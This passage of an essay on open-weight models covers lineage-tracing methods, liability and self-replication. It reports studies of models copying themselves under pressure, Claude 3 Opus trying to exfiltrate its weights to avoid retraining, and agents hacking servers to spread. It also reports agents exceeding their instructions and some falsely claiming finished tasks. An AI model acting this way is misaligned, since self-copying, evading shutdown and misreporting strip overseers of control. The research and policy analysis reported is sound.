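MoTHer, the program mentioned earlier that infers family trees from weights, first measures how far apart models are. In *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024) compared each layer of one model with the same layer of another and averaged the differences. In a test family of 21 models, this distance matched the number of steps between two models in the family tree almost perfectly. A small distance therefore suggests that two models are parent and child, but it doesn't show which is the parent.

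To find the direction, MoTHer uses kurtosis, a measure of how much a set of numbers is dominated by extreme values:

kurtosis = average of (*w* − μ)⁴ ÷ [average of (*w* − μ)²]²

Here *w* is a weight and μ is the average weight in its layer. Suppose a layer has ten weights: four of 1, four of −1, one of 3 and one of −3. Their average is zero, their average square is 2.6 and their average fourth power is 17, so the kurtosis is 17/2.6², or about 2.5. If training shrinks the two extreme weights to 2 and −2, the kurtosis falls to about 1.6. Horwitz and colleagues found that extreme weights usually become more common during a model's general training and rarer during fine-tuning. If two fine-tunes are closely related, the one with the higher kurtosis is therefore probably the parent. The program then looks for the family tree that best fits both the distances and the directions.

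On four collections of 105 models each, the program placed between 83 and 100 per cent of the links correctly. Compressing half the models to 16 or 8 bits per weight lowered its accuracy by less than one percentage point. This is encouraging for tracing repackaged models, though home users often have 4-bit versions. For five versions of Stable Diffusion, the program got all but one link right.

These are good results, but the conditions were favourable. The 105-model collections were image classifiers the researchers had fine-tuned themselves, and the program was given the number of families and the kind of training each model had received. The program also assumes that every model has one parent. A small extra experiment identified both parents of merged models, but only from a list of three candidates. Someone trying to hide a model's origin might also alter the weights in ways the experiments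 didn't include.

*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* describes a method that works without the weights, as long as the model reports how probable it finds a given text. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the training examples, and a child inherits that rise from its parent. For each candidate parent, the program measures how much more probable the child finds examples of each task that somebody in the family trained on. It then calculates

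score = largest gain − the larger of (second-largest gain, size of the largest loss)

Suppose an insurer fine-tunes Alder-Contracts on letters to customers and publishes the result as Alder-Letters. Compared with Alder, the new model has gained 0.4 on contracts and 0.3 on letters, so Alder's score as its parent is 0.4 − 0.3, or 0.1. Compared with Alder-Contracts, it has gained 0.3 on letters and nothing on contracts, so the score is 0.3. The program therefore correctly picks Alder-Contracts as the parent. If it tests Alder-Letters as the parent of Alder-Contracts instead, the score is −0.3, because Alder-Contracts is 0.3 worse on letters.

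In 25 families of seven or nine language models, this method identified the right parent 74 per cent of the time when given the actual training examples and 56 per cent when given only similar ones. Guessing would have been right at most 17 per cent of the time. In the same families, comparing weights found every link between parent and child, but not which of the two was the parent. An investigator who can download the weights should therefore compare them, and keep the other method for models available only through an API.

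### Gaps in the family tree

Both methods can go wrong when an intermediate model is missing. If the Lisbon law firm deletes Alder-Contracts and no copy turns up, Alder-Letters will look like a direct child of Alder. An investigator who found that Alder-Letters answered harmful requests might blame the insurer, although the law firm's fine-tuning weakened the refusals. Such gaps occur in practice, as many models with descendants on Hugging Face have disappeared from the site.

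A gap in the family tree also makes it harder to warn people about a flaw. Malicious prompts developed against a base model work better on its descendants than prompts developed against unrelated models do. Someone who discovers such a prompt for Alder-Contracts would want to alert everyone who uses a model made from it, but can reach them all only if the tree is complete.

Uploaders often omit the information that would fill these gaps. In 2024 Horwitz and colleagues analysed the pages of more than 800,000 models on Hugging Face. About 290,000 had no model card, and another 180,000 had a card with nothing useful about the model's origin. Together these made up about 60 per cent of the models. Many of the remaining cards named only the original base model. The researchers manually checked 500 cards and estimated that fewer than half of the remaining cards named the actual parent, so at most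 about a fifth of all models had a card that did. Some of the others may have been trained from scratch and had no parent to name.

Nobody appears to have repeated this count. In January 2026, 498 of the 500 most downloaded models had a card, but popular models were probably always better documented than the rest. Developers also seldom disclose that they trained a model on text written by another model. A model trained from scratch on such text inherits no weights, so comparing weights wouldn't reveal the connection.

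Even a complete family tree of models identifies only models and accounts, not the people behind them. A hub may have only an email address for an uploader. People who never upload anything are harder still to identify, even when an internet scan finds their servers.

### What each party can know and prevent

dri.es' *Responsibility follows control*, an essay by the founder of the web publishing software Drupal, proposes that each party should answer for the decisions it controls. It compares AI with cars. Manufacturers must meet safety standards, drivers must pass a test, and in many American states a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later causes harm. The next table applies this idea to open-weight models.

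| Party | What they can know | What they can prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | What the model can do, including after the modifications they test | Publication, and some abilities if they filter the training data |
| Hub | Who uploaded a file, how they describe it and whether it matches a banned file | Further downloads from the site |
| Repackager | The model's name, parent and description, and its behaviour if they test it | A convenient version for home computers |
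| Host | Who the customer is and, if it checks, what they ask for | Misuse on its own machines |
| User | What they intend to do | The misuse itself |

American law currently gives developers little reason to withhold model weights. Nobel and colleagues explain that open licences almost always disclaim liability, and that courts generally don't award damages for purely financial losses in negligence cases. A developer can also argue that it didn't cause the harm because it had no control over how others used the weights. Publishing weights, the most irreversible kind of release, may therefore carry the least legal risk. By contrast, a developer that publishes its safety tests gives future plaintiffs evidence that it knew of a danger.

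One remedy would be to hold developers liable for physical harm from reckless releases while protecting those who publish honest test results. Liability would make sense for dangers a developer could have found by testing the model's worst version. But blaming Alder's developer for every fraudulent letter would be unfair, because writing honest letters takes the same ability.

Hubs are the most promising place for new duties because there are few of them, governments can find them, and they have both the files and the uploaders' accounts. The dri.es essay proposes making them responsible for recording where models come from and checking that files are intact. A hub could also compare weights to identify parent models that weren't recorded. In a speed test, Horwitz and colleagues compared 10,000 small simulated models in about five minutes on an ordinary processor. Language models are far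 larger, but a hub could reduce the work by comparing each upload with only the few hundred most popular base models.

Nobel and colleagues raise the possibility of making hosts liable for misuse they could have foreseen and prevented. A host can close a fraudster's account only if it monitors what customers do, but some customers use open models to keep their work private. Companies could be required to read a model's documentation before building products on it, but this would help little if the documentation page was empty, as it was for more than a third of the models in the 2024 count.

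Repackagers know less about the models they convert than their influence suggests. Someone who has converted 26,000 models can't have examined each one, but they could still be required to preserve the parent model's name and licence, which a program can do automatically. A government that wanted to discourage repackaged copies of uncensored models would need to approach only a few people, though it might not be able to identify them.

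### Costs, relocation and private use

Nobel and colleagues warn that broad liability could leave the field to the biggest firms. A hobbyist who earns nothing from a model can't pay a lawyer to defend it. Researchers who remove a model's refusals to study them could face the same legal claims as people who do it for criminals. The EU's high threshold avoids most of this harm, but it also exempts people who remove safeguards. A rule based on what a modification does and how many people download the result would be better targeted, though harder to apply.

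If one country made its hubs remove a model, users could still download it from a hub in another country. In 2026, US officials considered measures that could have restricted American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, and more than 230 companies and organisations signed a letter defending open weights. Under the test proposed in the dri.es essay, a government could block a release only if the model made a catastrophe much easier and the ban would meaningfully reduce the danger instead of shifting access abroad. A ban on importing weights would be harder to enforce than a ban on publishing them. Nobel and colleagues think an import ban would require invasive surveillance, because anyone can send a copy over the internet.

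National rules still have some use after relocation because, as with removal from a single hub, some casual users won't look for another source, though determined criminals probably will.

Private use is the hardest to deter, because a penalty works only if people expect to be caught. Suppose a fraudster expects to make €5,000 with a private copy of Alder and risks a fine of €100,000. The expected fine exceeds the gain only if the chance of punishment is above 5 per cent. If police could detect the crime only by finding the model on a laptop, the chance would be close to zero, and doubling the fine would make little difference.

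Most serious misuse leaves other evidence, however. Victims of fraud report it, and police can trace the payments without knowing which model wrote the letters. Someone who makes sexual images and never shows them to anyone leaves no such evidence. Even if possession is an offence, they will rarely be caught unless police search their computer for another reason.

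## Could published models spread without anyone deciding to copy them?

Boudry and his critics mostly have people in mind when they discuss who decides which published models to copy. Software agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task by running commands on a computer, can now make some of those decisions. Unlike people, these programs can't be deterred from copying a model by the threat of punishment.

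Suppose the programmer of the note-taking application tells an agent to set it up on three new servers. The agent installs a copy of Alder-Contracts on each, as the programmer wanted. Next the programmer asks only for faster replies, and the agent rents a fourth server and installs another copy there. Nobody requested that copy, but the programmer will see the bill and can delete the copy. Now suppose the programmer closes the business and forgets the servers, and the copies on them keep installing new copies elsewhere with nobody in charge.

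| How the copying starts | In tests | In the world |
|---|---|---|
| A person tells an agent to set up more copies | Yes, even on machines the agent first had to break into | Probably routine on people's own machines |
| An agent makes a copy as an unrequested step in a task | Yes, mostly under pressure that researchers created | Agents have taken other unrequested steps, but apparently not this one |
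| Copies keep themselves going with nobody in charge | Only in short chains that researchers could stop | No known case |

Even in the first case, a person may not decide which model gets copied. If the programmer asks for "a small model that's good at Portuguese", the agent chooses one. A million agents that all run on the same model might nearly all make the same choice, whereas a million hobbyists would choose many different models. Control would then be less dispersed than the number of holders suggests.

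### Copies that nobody requested

Evidence for the second case depends on how strongly the researchers hinted at copying. Wired's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026) describes a study by Xudong Pan, a computer scientist at Fudan University in Shanghai, and colleagues. Of the 32 models they tested, 11 copied themselves when given prompts such as "prevent yourself from being killed". That prompt is close to an instruction to copy, though it doesn't mention copying.

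*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which more than half the models tried to copy themselves when they were under operational pressure and had access to a cluster of machines. It also cites an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus on documents stating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to copy its weights out in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent in a control condition.

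By contrast, the British AI Security Institute's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* found no evidence that models spontaneously try to copy themselves. This fits with the earlier results if models try to copy themselves mainly when their situation gives them a reason to. This possibility is only partly reassuring for open weights, because people who have the weights will put models in many situations that no developer has tested.

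Outside tests, agents have gone well beyond their instructions without copying themselves. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and in a separate incident the company's agents used a public wiki as a shared message board. *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026) reports sceptics' objection that these agents were pursuing goals people had set. The computer scientist Vishal Misra blamed lax security and said the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do". The sceptics may be right about the agents' goals, but an agent that copies itself to finish somebody's task still makes a copy that nobody asked for. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) concludes that AI systems have already broken into other people's systems and out of their own confinement, but that full escape remains hypothetical.

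### Testing the skills separately

To spread without help, an agent would need to do much more than copy a file. The AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, a set of tests published in 2025, divides the job into four parts: obtaining the weights, installing them on new machines, getting money or computing power, and keeping the copies from being shut down. It covers these with 20 families of tasks.

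The institute tested seven leading models, counting a task as passed if any one of ten attempts succeeded. The best model passed more than half the time on 15 of the 20 task families, or 9 of the 20 in their hardest versions. But if attempts are independent, a model with only a 6.7 per cent chance of success on each attempt will pass about half the time (1 − 0.933¹⁰ ≈ 0.5). An agent that has to complete many steps in a row, with few chances to retry, needs to be much more reliable than that.

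The models were good at renting computers through providers' websites and handling cryptocurrency, but bad at passing identity checks, getting past realistic protections on weights, and setting up copies that would keep running. Some claimed to have finished tasks they hadn't started, and some refused after noticing that the test was a simulation, so the scores may understate what they could do.

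Scores have risen quickly. On 11 of the 20 families, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. The AI Security Institute still thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and warned that passing every separate test wouldn't prove that a model can do the whole job.

### Testing the whole process

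In May 2026, Air and colleagues, most of whom work at Palisade Research, tested the steps together. They told agents to break into a deliberately vulnerable server, copy a model onto it and get the copy to answer questions. The Claude models couldn't copy their own weights, so they copied a Qwen model's.

| Model running the agent | Attempts | Attempts without a refusal | Took over the server | Left a working copy |
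|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 47 | 30 | 9 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 31 | 25 | 4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 48 | 28 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 37 | 37 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 36 | 35 | 29 |

Most failures came after the break-in, when agents couldn't find the model's files, didn't finish transferring them, or couldn't get the copy to respond. Air and colleagues attribute these failures mainly to transfers timing out and agents running out of room for the text they were working with. Better software around the same weights might therefore raise the success rate, so a developer's tests before release could miss much of what a model will later be able to do.

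Air and colleagues leave refusals out of their success rates. Counting them as failures would lower Qwen3.5-122B's rate from 19 to 7 per cent. The higher figure is more informative for a published model, because anyone can remove its refusals.

The copies could also make further copies. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on a machine in Canada. In 2 hours and 41 minutes, it spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India, with each copy setting up the next. Nobody intervened until the researchers ended the experiment.

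Such a chain would keep growing only if *m*, the average number of further copies that each copy leads to, were above 1. If an agent succeeds with one target in three, as Qwen3.6-27B did in the main test, each copy must find and attack three equally vulnerable targets to bring *m* up to 1. At Qwen3.5-122B's 9 per cent success rate on its second server, each copy must find about eleven. Air and colleagues didn't test whether agents could find targets, because they gave them the address. The servers also had a single flaw and none of the defences a company would normally add. They think the main obstacle outside the test would be finding servers that are reachable, vulnerable and powerful enough to run the model.

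### Copies on household gadgets

If a model could run on cheap devices, many more machines could host it. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, describe Anthropic's tests of this. They split a version of Google's Gemma 4 with 26 billion weights across 15 television boxes that cost about $55 each. It produced less than half a token per second, so a 100-word reply (about 130 tokens) would take more than four minutes.

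In a separate test, Zhou and Freeman built a simulated network of eight such devices and told an agent on one of them to spread to the rest. Z.AI's GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model to complete every step, and it reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Models with 30 billion weights or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 on this test by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

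The software executive Gregory Kurtzer objected that the researchers launched the agents with their own program, prompted them to spread, and used target machines that didn't require a password. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, quotes him as saying "The experiment was engineered to succeed". Kurtzer is right that the experiment doesn't show an outbreak is imminent. It does show that breaking in isn't the only obstacle for small models, because most of them failed even when the machines were open.

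Zhou and Freeman expect the number of infected devices to double every few days. If it doubled every three days, one device would become two million in about nine weeks, provided that nobody responded and there were enough vulnerable devices. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*, reports that a network of that size would have only about as much computing power as 40 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At the prices Air and colleagues give, renting those chips would cost $100 to $160 an hour, so a criminal who wanted computing power would do better to rent it. The network of infected devices would be dangerous because nobody could switch it off from one place.

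### What open weights change

The weights of a closed model are hard to obtain because its developer guards the files. An agent running on Alder can download Alder from a hub, as anyone can. In some of Air and colleagues' tests, agents downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the machine they were running on, although nobody had suggested it. The hub's staff could block such downloads, but in most successful attempts the agent copied the files directly, and the new copy needed nothing more from outside. Alder's developer could stop an agent that used its API by closing the account, but it couldn't stop a copy with its own weights that way.

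A copy still needs a computer and electricity, and it can keep running only if the machine's owner doesn't notice or doesn't care. The chip that Qwen3.6-27B ran on rents for $1 to $2 an hour, or $730 to $1,460 a month. If no person pays, the copy has to earn the money or use someone else's machine without paying. In RepliBench, models had some success persuading simulated people to give them money, but they always failed the identity check needed to use ordinary financial services.

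A copy on a hijacked machine runs at the owner's expense, but the owner may notice that the machine has slowed down. An expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* says that moving hundreds of gigabytes through a monitored company network would look suspicious. Qwen3.5-122B's files total about 119 gigabytes. The compressed Alder is only 4 gigabytes, about the size of a film, and owners who leave model servers open to the internet and rarely update them might not notice it. Smaller models are easier to hide but have so far been less able to spread.

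### Is there a plan for losing control of an open model?

Some people who work on AI safety argue that nobody has a workable plan for published models that spread on their own. Most research on controlling AI assumes that whoever runs a model wants to keep it under control, but some holders of a published model won't take even basic precautions. In 2023 an anonymous developer told an agent named ChaosGPT to destroy humanity. It achieved nothing, but future holders could give the same instruction to a far more capable model.

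The argument's second step is that governments have perhaps a year between a dangerous ability appearing in a closed model and open models catching up. In that time they would need to agree on restrictions in every country where a developer might publish, and enforcing them against private holders could require very intrusive surveillance. Companies' own rules may not help much. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI once treated autonomous replication as a reason to require stronger safeguards, but that neither does so in its current framework. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, nevertheless warned in September 2026 that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months.

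One reply is that the leading developers will see the danger first, warn everyone and use their stronger models for defence. This works only if developers report what they find and others act on it. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, Z.AI delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks but still published it the following month.

Another reply is that uncontrolled copies would have very little computing power compared with companies and governments. This is a strong reason to doubt that they could outcompete everyone else, but it is less reassuring about harms that need little computing power, such as giving someone instructions for a weapon.

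Defenders also have ordinary ways to fight worms, programs that spread from machine to machine. Internet providers could detect large files moving between televisions that don't normally communicate, and cut off the infected customers. Companies that rent out computers can check who is paying. These measures would probably contain copies as slow and conspicuous as those in the 2026 tests, so the claim that there is "no plan" is too strong for today's small models. But Air and colleagues' agents needed only 30 to 60 minutes per copy, while companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion. If small models become able to find their own targets, defenders would have to respond much faster than they do now.

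### Where domestication would end

Boudry and Friederich limit their domestication argument to reproduction under human supervision. The argument clearly covers the programmer who orders three copies. If an unrequested fourth copy appears on the bill, the programmer can still delete it, but did not decide to make it. If the programmer stops reading the bills, the argument no longer applies to unrequested copies.

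Losing control of the copying wouldn't immediately start the evolution that Hendrycks fears. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) points out that perfect copies don't evolve, because there are no differences for selection to act on. Its experiment introduced variation with a program that made small random changes to a tiny model's weights each time it copied them. A worm that carried exact copies of Alder could infect a million machines, and every copy would still have the traits that people had given Alder.

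Variation could still come from people releasing several different derivatives. The ones that spread fastest would become the most common, even if none of them changed. Copies can also pass on information outside their weights. In Anthropic's tests, small models left notes for later copies of themselves, and their success rate at setting up a model rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent in later ones. If some notes helped copies spread more than others, selection could favour those notes even if the weights stayed the same.

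People would still affect which copies survived, but they would no longer choose which models to copy. Owners of infected machines would delete the copies they noticed, leaving the ones that were hardest to notice, much as an antibiotic leaves behind the bacteria that resist it.
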